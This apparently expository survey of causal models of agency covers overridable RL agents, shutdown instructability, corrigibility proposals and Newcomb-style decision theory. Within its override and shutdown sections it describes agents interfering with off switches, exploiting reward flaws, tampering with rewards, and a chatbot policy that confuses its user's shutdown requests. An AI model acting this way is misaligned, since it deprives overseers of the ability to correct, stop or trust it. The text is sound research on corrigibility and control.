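The first row is mainly a check on the method. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function with exactly the form the coarse model uses, so under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting each country is an agent in the required sense. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect translation. Median voting doesn't guarantee that a country is such an agent, so its low error is more informative.

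The random dictator's result is harder to interpret. Once the lottery has picked the dictators, each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's preferences. The model fails because it has to make one prediction for each country without information about who will be in charge. A coarse model that treated a country's preferences as random might do better.

The low errors are also weaker evidence of agency than they appear. In the coarse model's equilibrium, each country's pollution is

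$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q_W$$

Jørgensen and colleagues estimate $D_c/B_c$ beforehand, and the network outputs $A_c/B_c$ for each country. By setting these five ratios, the network can reproduce any five pollution levels, and its input includes the changes to every country's citizens. A low error therefore shows that pollution levels follow predictably from citizens' preferences, as they do under the first two rules but not under a lottery. It doesn't show that the countries respond to each other as agents would. A stricter test would let each country's ratio depend only on changes to its own citizens.

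A simulation like this can show that the definition of a collective agent leads to something measurable, and where the measurement is too lenient. It provides little evidence about actual countries, because the experimenters specified the citizens' utilities, gave the countries utilities of the same form, and assumed that everyone had reached an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say that they put simplicity ahead of realism.

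### A human and a robot with one goal

The labelling procedure can also merge separate agents. Kenton and colleagues show this with an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a utility but only the human knows what it depends on, such as whether the human wants tea or coffee. The human makes a decision $H_1$ that the robot can see, such as placing a cup on the left or the right of the table. The robot responds with $R_1$, and each then makes one more decision, $H_2$ and $R_2$. All four decisions affect the shared utility U.

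Kenton and colleagues believe that the discovery procedure produces the right mechanised graph for this game. But terminal edges run from Ũ to all four decision rules, so the labelling procedure returns a diagram in which one agent makes all of the human's and the robot's decisions. This breaks the assumption that separate agents form separate pieces of the graph.

Two agents that want the same thing may behave differently from a single agent, so merging them in a model is not always harmless. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice. Two agents can also settle on 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two solutions, while the coarse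 model that merges the agents has only one, so the coarse model is not an abstraction of the detailed one.

Whether two agents with a shared utility count as one can depend on their principle of rationality as well as their goals. Under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality, each agent chooses as though the other will respond in the best way to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the one-agent model becomes a strong mechanised abstraction. The labelling procedure merges the agents whether or not they reason this way.

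Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version of the procedure could separate the human from the robot by testing for sufficient recall. A game has sufficient recall if no agent's own decision rules depend on each other in a loop. In the drinks example, the robot needs to know the human's rule for placing the cup to tell what the cup's position means, and the best place for the cup depends on how the robot will interpret it, so their rules form a loop. A single agent making both decisions would have to know which drink was wanted when it placed the cup and then forget before fetching the drink.

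The test wouldn't settle every case. If the robot could also see which drink the human wanted, along with all earlier decisions, there would be no loop and the procedure would still merge the two. A single agent that really was forgetful would also produce a loop, so the procedure could wrongly classify it as two agents.

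## An agent whose actions a human can override

In the drinks example, the human could guide the robot only by giving it a sign. Supervisors can often also override a system's choice, so that a different action takes effect. For example, a safety driver can take the wheel, and an engineer can stop a robot arm before it hits something. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines what a reinforcement learning program learns when this happens repeatedly during training.

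### Chosen and executed actions

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy π(a | s) that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

Langlois and Everitt add one component, a function

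$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

that gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this equals π(a | s). The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. They call π the virtual policy and the behaviour that actually results the empirical policy. The function depends on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would act elsewhere before letting it continue. It can also represent damaged motors or limits on which actions are allowed.

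Here is an invented example. A delivery robot chooses between route A, which pays 10, and route B, which pays 6. Half the time, a human replaces A with a stop worth 0. The human never interferes with B. Choosing A is therefore worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

A policy that responds to the override's mechanism takes B, because 6 is more than 5, while one that doesn't respond takes A, because 10 is more than 6. Both would take A if the human replaced A less than 40 per cent of the time.

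### What each learning algorithm compares

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a rating for every action in every state. The rating estimates the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best-rated action in the next state. After each step, the program updates the rating of the action that took effect. So when the human replaces A with a stop, the resulting 0 updates the rating of stopping and leaves the rating of A unchanged. The rating of A depends only on runs in which the robot took that route, so it settles at 10, and the robot keeps choosing A however often the human stops it.

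Langlois and Everitt prove that this holds in general. Q-learning converges to the ratings that would be correct without overrides, as long as every action takes effect infinitely often in every state. That condition fails if, for example, the human replaces A every time, because the program then can't learn A's reward.

Evolution strategies, by contrast, try out whole policies and favour the ones that earn the most. "Choose A" earns 5 on average and "choose B" earns 6, so they arrive at B.

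A third algorithm, Sarsa, rates an action using the next action instead of the best one. With overrides, "the next action" could mean the one the policy picks or the one that takes effect. Virtual Sarsa uses the first and, like Q-learning, ends up ignoring overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the second. It allows for overrides in later steps but ignores the one that might hit its current choice. (It can also fail to settle, because its equations sometimes have no solution.)

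To see all three patterns, suppose the robot can take a side road worth 5.5 before it reaches the junction between A and B. Ignoring discounting, the programs behave as follows:

| Program | Value it gives the junction | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | 10 | goes on and chooses A | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | takes the side road | 5.5 |
| Evolution strategies | 6 | goes on and chooses B | 6 |

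Empirical Sarsa would still choose A at the junction, since it assigns A a value of 10 there. It takes the side road because it expects the human to stop it half the time.

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues found that Sarsa takes overrides into account while Q-learning ignores them. They suspected that this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning learns about the best one. But Virtual Sarsa also learns about its own policy, and it ignores overrides. Whether an algorithm takes overrides into account depends on the quantity it is designed to estimate.

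### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four programs in a small environment of their own. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for proper completion is 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 higher in either case. Before a real run, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

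Each program learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept aborting their runs. By the payoffs above, that earns −2.6 on average. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, which earns 0.6. An agent that always chose the real task and did it properly would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies learned a policy adapted to the supervisor's rule and earned the most.

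Even so, Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four algorithms, because the supervisor can see from how these two behave that the reward is flawed.

They also used two grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may interrupt the agent as long as an off switch still works. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, because they don't account for changes to their actions, even harmful ones. The other two programs avoided the whisky but interfered with the switch.

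Designers can get both cases right by choosing what the program records. Suppose the robot's log records "chose A" even when the human stopped it. Q-learning then averages the rewards of 10 and 0, rates A at 5, and takes B. A designer could use this method to make a program take whisky into account and still ignore the off switch. The method works only if the change to the action depends on what the policy picks in the current state, so it fails when a supervisor inspects the rest of the policy.

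### The policy drawn as a decision

Langlois and Everitt explained these differences with an influence diagram in which the policy, Π, is a decision node. An arrow runs into Π from $\mathcal{P}_A$, which is also an ordinary node. Kenton and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't observe the override when it acts, though a reader could take this arrow for an information link and conclude that it does. The robot sees only the state when it picks a route.

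The original diagram is defensible if it is read as Langlois and Everitt describe it, as the problem of choosing a whole policy for each $\mathcal{P}_A$. They note that a learning program's policy can depend on $\mathcal{P}_A$ even if the program doesn't observe it. But Π is then a decision rule drawn the same way as an action, and a reader can't tell from the diagram which of the two it is.

Kenton and colleagues use both layers instead. At the object level, the state has an arrow into the agent's choice D, and D affects later states only through X, the action that takes effect. No arrow runs from the override into D. In the mechanism layer, X̃ describes how the human replaces actions, and an arrow X̃ → D̃ shows that the agent's decision rule D̃ depends on X̃.

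The difference matters in the route example. If the robot really could see, before choosing, whether the human would stop it on A that day, it could take A on the free days and B on the others. It would then earn

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$$

An analyst who misread the original diagram would predict this behaviour, but a robot that sees only the state can't earn more than 6.

The arrow X̃ → D̃ also depends on the learning algorithm. Kenton and colleagues draw it because ignoring the override is generally not optimal, and their method assumes that agents choose optimally. A robot trained by Q-learning has the same object-level diagram but lacks this arrow, because its decision rule stays the same no matter how often the human overrides it.

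The labelling procedure would not even label that robot's choice as a decision. If the human ignored the choice and picked the route by tossing a coin, the choice would have no effects, but the program would still learn each route's payoff and would switch from A to B if the payoffs were swapped. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ therefore fails the second condition for a terminal edge. This fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because the program adapts to the consequences of executed actions but not to those of its own choices.

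### Seeing an override and being shaped by it

Whether an agent sees an intervention now and whether past interventions shaped its policy are separate questions. The route example covers all four combinations:

| | Policy not shaped by overrides | Policy shaped by overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Can't see today's override** | always A, average 5 | always B, average 6 |
| **Sees today's override** | always A, average 5 | A on free days, B on others, average 8 |

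Hiding each override from the robot therefore doesn't stop overrides from influencing it. If training rewards whole policies, the robot learns to take B without detecting the human. If the human stopped intervening after training, the robot's frozen policy would keep taking B for a reward of 6 when A would give 10.

A *shield* is a program that blocks unsafe actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A post-shield changes the policy's choice after it is made, so it acts on the path from D to X. A pre-shield gives the policy a set of allowed choices as an input, which adds an information link into D and would let a suitably trained robot earn 8. Either kind can be converted into the other, so two systems can enforce the same limits while giving the agent different information.

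An experiment with simulated drones shows that information about overrides can matter a good deal. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies with memory while a supervisor sometimes took over for 5 to 20 steps. The standard policy received no notice of these takeovers. Three other designs received their own last proposed action and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it.

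The experimenters then compared pairs of flights that were the same except for an override. With the standard policy, 15 per cent of the overridden flights ended in a collision after the drone regained control, while the matching flights did not. With the other designs, the figure was 4 to 6 per cent. Those designs also processed the extra inputs in new ways, so the flag may not explain the whole improvement. The main tests took place in a simplified two-dimensional world.

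Part of the harm came through the drone's memory. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an overridden flight into a drone on the undisturbed path, collisions rose by 4.6 per cent. An override can therefore affect later choices within a single run even though the decision rule stays fixed. This influence is at the object level because the memory is an input to the rule.

An agent can see an intervention and still handle it badly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six language models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew the request partway through. The agents received the new instructions but often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

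Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, attribute a similar problem to standard training. In one of their tasks, a group must decide which of the cards U, S, 8 and 9 to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is U and 9, but a partner may suggest 8. They use a modified-action process to argue that a model with standard training is generally not optimal at judging such suggestions. Their remedy penalises a model when its reply differs from the one it would give if told that the suggestion wouldn't help.

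The analogy with overrides is loose, because the partner's suggestion reaches the model as an observation and nobody replaces the model's reply. If training had included the partner and rewarded the right outcome, the ordinary theory would apply. The theorem allows for this with an exception for cases where the reward fully captures the partner's influence.

Safety guidance mostly concerns the object level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent be unable to tamper with these controls. It advises developers to build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges. Such controls protect the step from D to X, but they do not determine whether the agent's training included overrides or whether the learning algorithm let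 those overrides shape the policy.

### Causal definitions of human control

In a modified-action process, the human's replacement always takes effect. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, drop this assumption and ask when a human is in control. In their model, an AI system makes a decision $D_1$, the human makes a request H, and the system makes a second decision $D_2$. H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the system has shut down, and U is the human's utility. Because $D_2$ and S are separate variables, the model can represent a system that tries to shut down and fails, or a human who unplugs it.

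They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If someone sets the request to "shut down", the system shuts down for certain: $P^\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better for them than letting the system continue. The system's behaviour must leave the human able to do this.
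- **Caution.** Shutting the system down never leaves the human with an expected utility below a neutral level of zero: $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

The intervention in the first condition matters because a system whose user never requests shutdown never disobeys, but it might ignore a request if one came. A weaker version of the definition covers only requests that actually occur.

The alternative is *shutdown alignment*, where the system shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anybody asks. This suits systems that nobody can watch constantly. Carey and Everitt prove that instructability benefits the human, and that alignment does too if the system is also cautious. They also prove that every instructable system is aligned. Not every aligned system is instructable.

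Their example is a chatbot. Suppose its user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from a longer conversation, and shutdown is worth 0. One policy leaves the user's judgement alone and obeys, so the conversation continues only when it helps, and the expected utility is 1/2. A second policy confuses the user into requesting the opposite of what they need, then does the opposite of what they request. The two reversals cancel out, so the expected utility is again 1/2.

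Carey and Everitt distinguish the policies using Alex Turner's idea of *non-obstruction*. A policy is non-obstructive if the human would do at least as well as under shutdown even if their values, and accordingly their requests, changed. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the second policy would give them −1, worse than the 0 from shutdown.

| Property | Policy that obeys | Policy with two reversals |
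|---|---|---|
| Benefits the user | yes | yes |
| Shutdown aligned | yes | yes |
| Shutdown instructable | yes | no |
| Non-obstructive | yes | no |

The main theorem covers changes in values and requests that leave a vigilant human vigilant. A policy is non-obstructive under all such changes exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. It doesn't need to be cautious, because non-obstruction is measured against shutdown, however bad shutdown may be.

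Under the definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), a policy only has to end up shut down. The paper acknowledges that an agent could meet this definition after resisting shutdown for a while, and describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced.

Carey and Everitt's definitions all hold the system's policy fixed. Setting H to 0 changes a single request. Non-obstruction replaces the equations for H and U but leaves the policy unchanged, so this is also an object-level change. A system could therefore meet all the definitions even if the same training would have produced a disobedient policy had people requested shutdown more often. Checking for that requires changing H̃ and retraining the system.

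### Designing for control

One way to stop requests from shaping a policy is to change what the system maximises. Utility indifference pays the system compensation when it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing one. Carey and Everitt show that its first decision is then made as if no request could come, so it may not keep itself ready to shut down. Causal indifference instead maximises

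$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)]$$

where $R^N$ rewards the normal task and $R^S$ rewards shutting down. This path-specific objective makes the system prepare for both requests but blocks the path from $D_1$ to H. It gives the system no reason to keep the human well informed, though, so vigilance has to come from elsewhere.

Carey and Everitt also propose maximising reward subject to their three conditions. This is guaranteed to work if at least one policy meets the conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that a designer who had that function could maximise it directly.

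Researchers still disagree about whether a system should be allowed to cause its own shutdown request. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify any goal so that the system neither prevents nor causes a shutdown button from being pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing requests, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the system's actions would lead to catastrophe. Vigilance is another reason to drop the ban, since a system may have to warn the human before they know to request shutdown.

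Another approach relies on the system's uncertainty about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an override is only a loss to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in the intervention. The robot that compares 5 with 6 is such an agent. Suppose instead that the human stops it only when A is blocked, and that driving into the obstruction would mean a loss of 20. Without the override, choosing A would be worth −5 on average, so the robot is better off if the human can stop it. Results of this kind require the agent to be suitably uncertain and the human to intervene for good reasons, and the case for deferring weakens if either condition does.

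*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted total reward meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with its rewards so that they stay high permanently. The result applies to agents that do maximise this total. Langlois and Everitt showed that many learning programs stop doing so once a human can replace their actions.

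## Newcomb's problem: a policy with effects that the action lacks

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before deciding whether to allow a real run, so the policy influenced the result before the agent acted. Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he named after the physicist William Newcomb.

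In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box. The agent knows all this, and also knows that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

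| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

People who take one box get an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. People who take both get

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

The money is already in place when the agent chooses. If the opaque box is full with probability m, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000m and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000, so taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever m is.

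The two arguments conflict even if the predictor is mediocre, since the averages favour one box at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

### A correlation without a path

Let D be the choice, P the prediction and U the money. The object-level causal graph is D → U ← P. There is no arrow from D to P because the prediction came first, and none from P to D because the agent can't see the prediction. The only path between D and P runs through the collider U, so by d-separation they should be independent, but the prediction matches the choice 99 per cent of the time.

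*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares three ways to represent the match. One draws an arrow from D to P that stands only for a correlation. This gives the right probabilities but the wrong causal structure. Read causally, the graph implies that forcing the agent's choice after the predictor has left would change the contents of the box. Another adds a common cause of D and P, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two.

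The third graph uses mechanisms and needs no separate predisposition. D̃ is the agent's decision rule, and P̃ determines how likely the predictor is to forecast each choice. The predictor has studied the agent, so P̃ depends on D̃, and the graph contains the path

$$\tilde D \to \tilde P \to P \to U$$

as well as D̃ → D → U. The action affects only whether the agent gets the extra thousand. The rule affects that and also whether the million is in the box. No influence runs backwards in time, because the agent had the rule before the predictor made the forecast.

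Like the arrow into the recommender's fitted predictor, the arrow from D̃ to P̃ leads into the mechanism of a non-decision variable, but this one starts from the agent's own rule.

### Three operations on the same graph

MacDermott and colleagues use this graph to characterise three decision theories by how each calculates the expected utility of an option.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | One box | Both boxes |
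|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D = d]$ | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D = d)]$ | 1,000,000m | 1,000,000m + 1,000 |
| Functional | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D = \tilde d)]$ | 990,000 | 11,000 |

An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence. Learning that D is "one box" is evidence about the rule D̃, and therefore about the prediction and the million. This holds only while the agent is unsure of its own rule, because if it knew D̃, D would give no further evidence about the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, mention a version of evidential decision theory, based on Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", that recommends taking both boxes.

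A causal decision theorist intervenes on the action. This cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the choice provides no evidence about the rule, and the chance that the box is full stays at m. In the terms used for the mouse, this is an object-level intervention. (One sentence in the paper by MacDermott and colleagues has the causal theory recommending one box, but their table of recommendations correctly has both.)

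A functional decision theorist intervenes on the decision rule D̃, which is a mechanism intervention, so the prediction changes along with the action. The results match the evidential theorist's, but the functional theorist follows arrows forwards from D̃, while the evidential theorist reasons back from the action D to its cause.

### When the agent can see the million

The evidential and functional theories give different recommendations in a variant called Transparent Newcomb, in which both boxes are clear. The predictor fills the second box only if it forecasts that the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. Because the agent sees the contents before choosing, the graph gains an information link from P to D.

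Suppose the agent sees the million. An evidential theorist conditions on this observation, and knowing P blocks the route from the choice back through the rule to the money. The choice now makes a difference only to the extra thousand, so the evidential theorist takes both boxes, as does the causal theorist.

The functional theorist asks which rule would have been best, without conditioning on what is in the box. A rule now covers two situations. An agent whose rule is to take one box if the million is there, and both if it isn't, expects

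$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

An agent that always takes both boxes expects $11,000, as before. The functional decision theorist therefore takes only the opaque box and gives up the visible $1,000.

MacDermott and colleagues call this refusal to condition on observations *updatelessness*. They point out that an agent can choose a rule instead of an action and still not be updateless. Someone who has seen the million and then picks the best rule given that fact will still pick one that takes both boxes, because the observation has already settled the prediction.

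If the predictor in this variant tried to forecast the actual choice, an agent could make every forecast wrong by following the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". The graph would also contain a loop, with the choice affecting the prediction and the prediction affecting the choice. Christopher Meacham avoids the problem by banning such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the prediction depend on what the agent's rule prescribes for a full box. Any rule is then possible, and the path D̃ → P̃ → P → D has no loop.

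### Six decision theories

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and its opponent run identical source code, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets 1,000,000 if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such cases more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect a system's code.

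The effect of setting the agent's rule depends on what the intervention changes. A physical intervention changes the result of compiling the code for this agent only. The twin's rule stays the same, because the shared code is a common cause of both rules and the intervention doesn't change it. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles wherever it runs, so the twin's rule changes too. A functional decision theorist uses the logical intervention and cooperates, while a causal decision theorist who chooses between rules but uses the physical intervention defects.

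MacDermott and colleagues therefore classify decision theories by two features. A theory can be evidential, causal or functional, and it can be updateful (choosing an action given the observations) or updateless (choosing a rule without conditioning on them).

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D, \mathrm{obs}]$ | one box | both | cooperate |
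| Updateful causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D), \mathrm{obs}]$, physical | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D), \mathrm{obs}]$, logical | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \tilde D]$ | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D)]$, physical | one box | one box | defect |
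| Updateless functional | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D)]$, logical | one box | one box | cooperate |

The standard versions of evidential and causal decision theory are updateful, while functional decision theory is normally updateless. MacDermott and colleagues believe the updateful version of functional decision theory is new. Roughly, it reverses the arrow from D̃ to D, so that choosing an action logically affects the rule.

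The updateless evidential and functional theories agree on all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think they diverge only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them cancer, while 1 per cent of people without it get cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000.

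An ordinary evidential theorist refrains from smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Causal and functional theorists smoke. On a mechanised graph, an arrow would run from the lesion into the agent's decision rule, whereas in Newcomb's problem the arrow runs from the rule to the predictor's forecast. Setting the rule cuts only the arrows into it, so doing this affects the forecast but not cancer.

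Experimenters can estimate the effects of physical interventions by randomly assigning actions or rules to similar agents. The functional theory relies on logical interventions, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet explain how to measure their effects, even in principle. They suggest the updateless evidential theory as an adequate substitute because it needs only correlations.

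### Does the agent control only the action?

Causal theorists can accept the mechanised graph and every number above, but they object that an agent standing in front of the boxes no longer controls the rule that the predictor studied. The agent can set only D, which has no effect on the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes one way to reconcile this view with the success of people who take one box, which is to treat Newcomb's problem as an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Before the predictor makes the forecast, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though actually taking one box later is irrational.

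*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the same answer with cases that could happen. A predictor could use statistical patterns among the participants to predict well enough for the two arguments to conflict. The participants have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Wolfgang Spohn holds that such a person has in effect already decided, and that thinking only reveals the decision. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion.

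Yudkowsky and Soares answer the causal theorist by asking whether she would accept a binding commitment to take one box, offered before the predictor makes the forecast. She would, because it makes the million much more likely. But she would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because it wouldn't reduce her risk of cancer. So the two problems differ even by her own standards, although in both her later action has no effect on the larger prize. The functional theorist acts as she would have wanted to commit herself to act, and gets the same result without the commitment.

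Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the causal theorist's comparison. If she has just walked away from a perfect predictor with 1,000 dollars, she will say that she would have got nothing by taking one box. But that could only have happened if the perfect predictor had made a mistake. To the charge that the problem rewards irrationality, they reply that the predictor pays people for what they will predictably do, however they reason.

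These replies don't force the causal theorist to change her view. She can say that the commitment is a different choice, made before the prediction is made, and that holding the prediction fixed is how one isolates what an action causes. The two sides agree about the diagram's arrows but disagree about which variable a deliberating agent sets.

Under the repeated-rounds interpretation of mechanisms, an intervention on D̃ also applies at the earlier time when the predictor studied the rule. Someone already facing the boxes can't physically change what the predictor studied. The functional theorist therefore has to treat that rule and the reasoning now under way as one function with one output. This is the logical notion of intervention, which nobody yet knows how to test.

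How the predictor works also matters, as a model by Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows. The model has an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory, but none from the action. Sjölander compares theories by the average payoff if everyone in a population followed the same one. Let Δ be the amount by which switching from the evidential to the causal theory raises the probability that the predictor expects both boxes. The causal theory does better if

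$$\Delta < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

If the predictor detects with 99 per cent accuracy what each theory leads people to do, Δ is 0.98, and followers of the evidential theory get 979,000 more on average. But if the predictor uses only traits such as age and education, which influence people's choices but don't change when their decision theory does, Δ is 0. Followers of the causal theory then get 1,000 more, however accurate the forecasts were before everyone switched.

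A good record of predictions is therefore not enough to establish the arrow from D̃ to P̃. If the predictor relies only on common causes like education, the problem has the structure of the smoking lesion, and a functional theorist should take both boxes too. This limits the force of Neal's realistic cases against policy-level theories, which can also recommend both boxes to the extent that the predictor uses background statistics.

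Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone deliberating can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. Choosing one box then gains an average of 500,000 from the chance that she is the simulation, whose choice fills the box, and loses an average of 500 from the chance that she is the participant. Neal concludes that the causal theory recommends one box here. This conclusion doesn't require appealing to the rule, because the simulated choice is an action that affects the prediction.

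### Influence through another agent's rule

When another agent adapts to a rule, the rule can also have effects that its actions lack. In a two-agent example from Kenton and colleagues, A's action affects only B's utility, while B's action affects A's utility.

Suppose Ann puts out seed every morning on the east or west side of her garden. A bird picks a side before it can see the seed, and gets fed if it picks the side with the seed. Ann only wants the bird on the east side, near her window. Let A be the side where Ann puts the seed, B the side the bird picks, and $U^A$ and $U^B$ the utilities of Ann and the bird, each 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

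In a single run, A affects $U^B$, and B affects both $U^A$ and $U^B$. No directed path leads from A to $U^A$. If Ann moves the seed one morning, the bird still goes to its usual side. But if she puts the seed in the west every morning, the bird learns to go west. Her rule therefore affects her utility through the bird's rule:

$$\tilde A \to \tilde B \to B \to U^A$$

Once the bird has adapted, a rule of always using the east side earns Ann 1, and a rule of always using the west side earns her 0. But where she puts the seed on any single morning makes no difference to what she earns.

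The labelling procedure identifies the bird as an agent because the bird's rule adapts when the payoff from each side changes. It fails to identify Ann as an agent because her rule doesn't adapt. The procedure's correctness theorem assumes that agents best-respond, and with the bird's rule held fixed, all of Ann's rules are equally good, whatever she wants, so under the theorem's tie-breaking assumption she always picks the same one.

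Nothing then changes Ann's rule, so no terminal edge leads into Ã or out of the mechanism of $U^A$. The procedure labels both A and $U^A$ as chance variables and returns a diagram in which the bird is the only agent. (The example also violates the assumption that an agent's action has a path to its own utility.)

The best-response assumption rules out using the bird this way. If Ann chose the east side because she knew the bird would adapt, and would switch to the west if she came to prefer the bird there, she would be strategising through the bird's rule, much as the leader in the earlier game did with the follower by announcing a commitment.

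Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the labelling procedure to agents like this. The experiments may also need to change, because the experimenter holds the bird's rule fixed when testing for an arrow from Ann's preferences to her rule. If Ann notices that the bird no longer follows the seed, she has no reason to move the seed, and the experimenter finds no arrow.

They also ask which agents would learn to use this kind of influence. In the garden, the answer depends on what a learning program compares. A program in Ann's place that compared the rewards of single mornings would find no difference between east and west, because the bird would already have chosen its side. A program that followed one rule until the bird adapted, then tried another, would learn to put the seed in the east.
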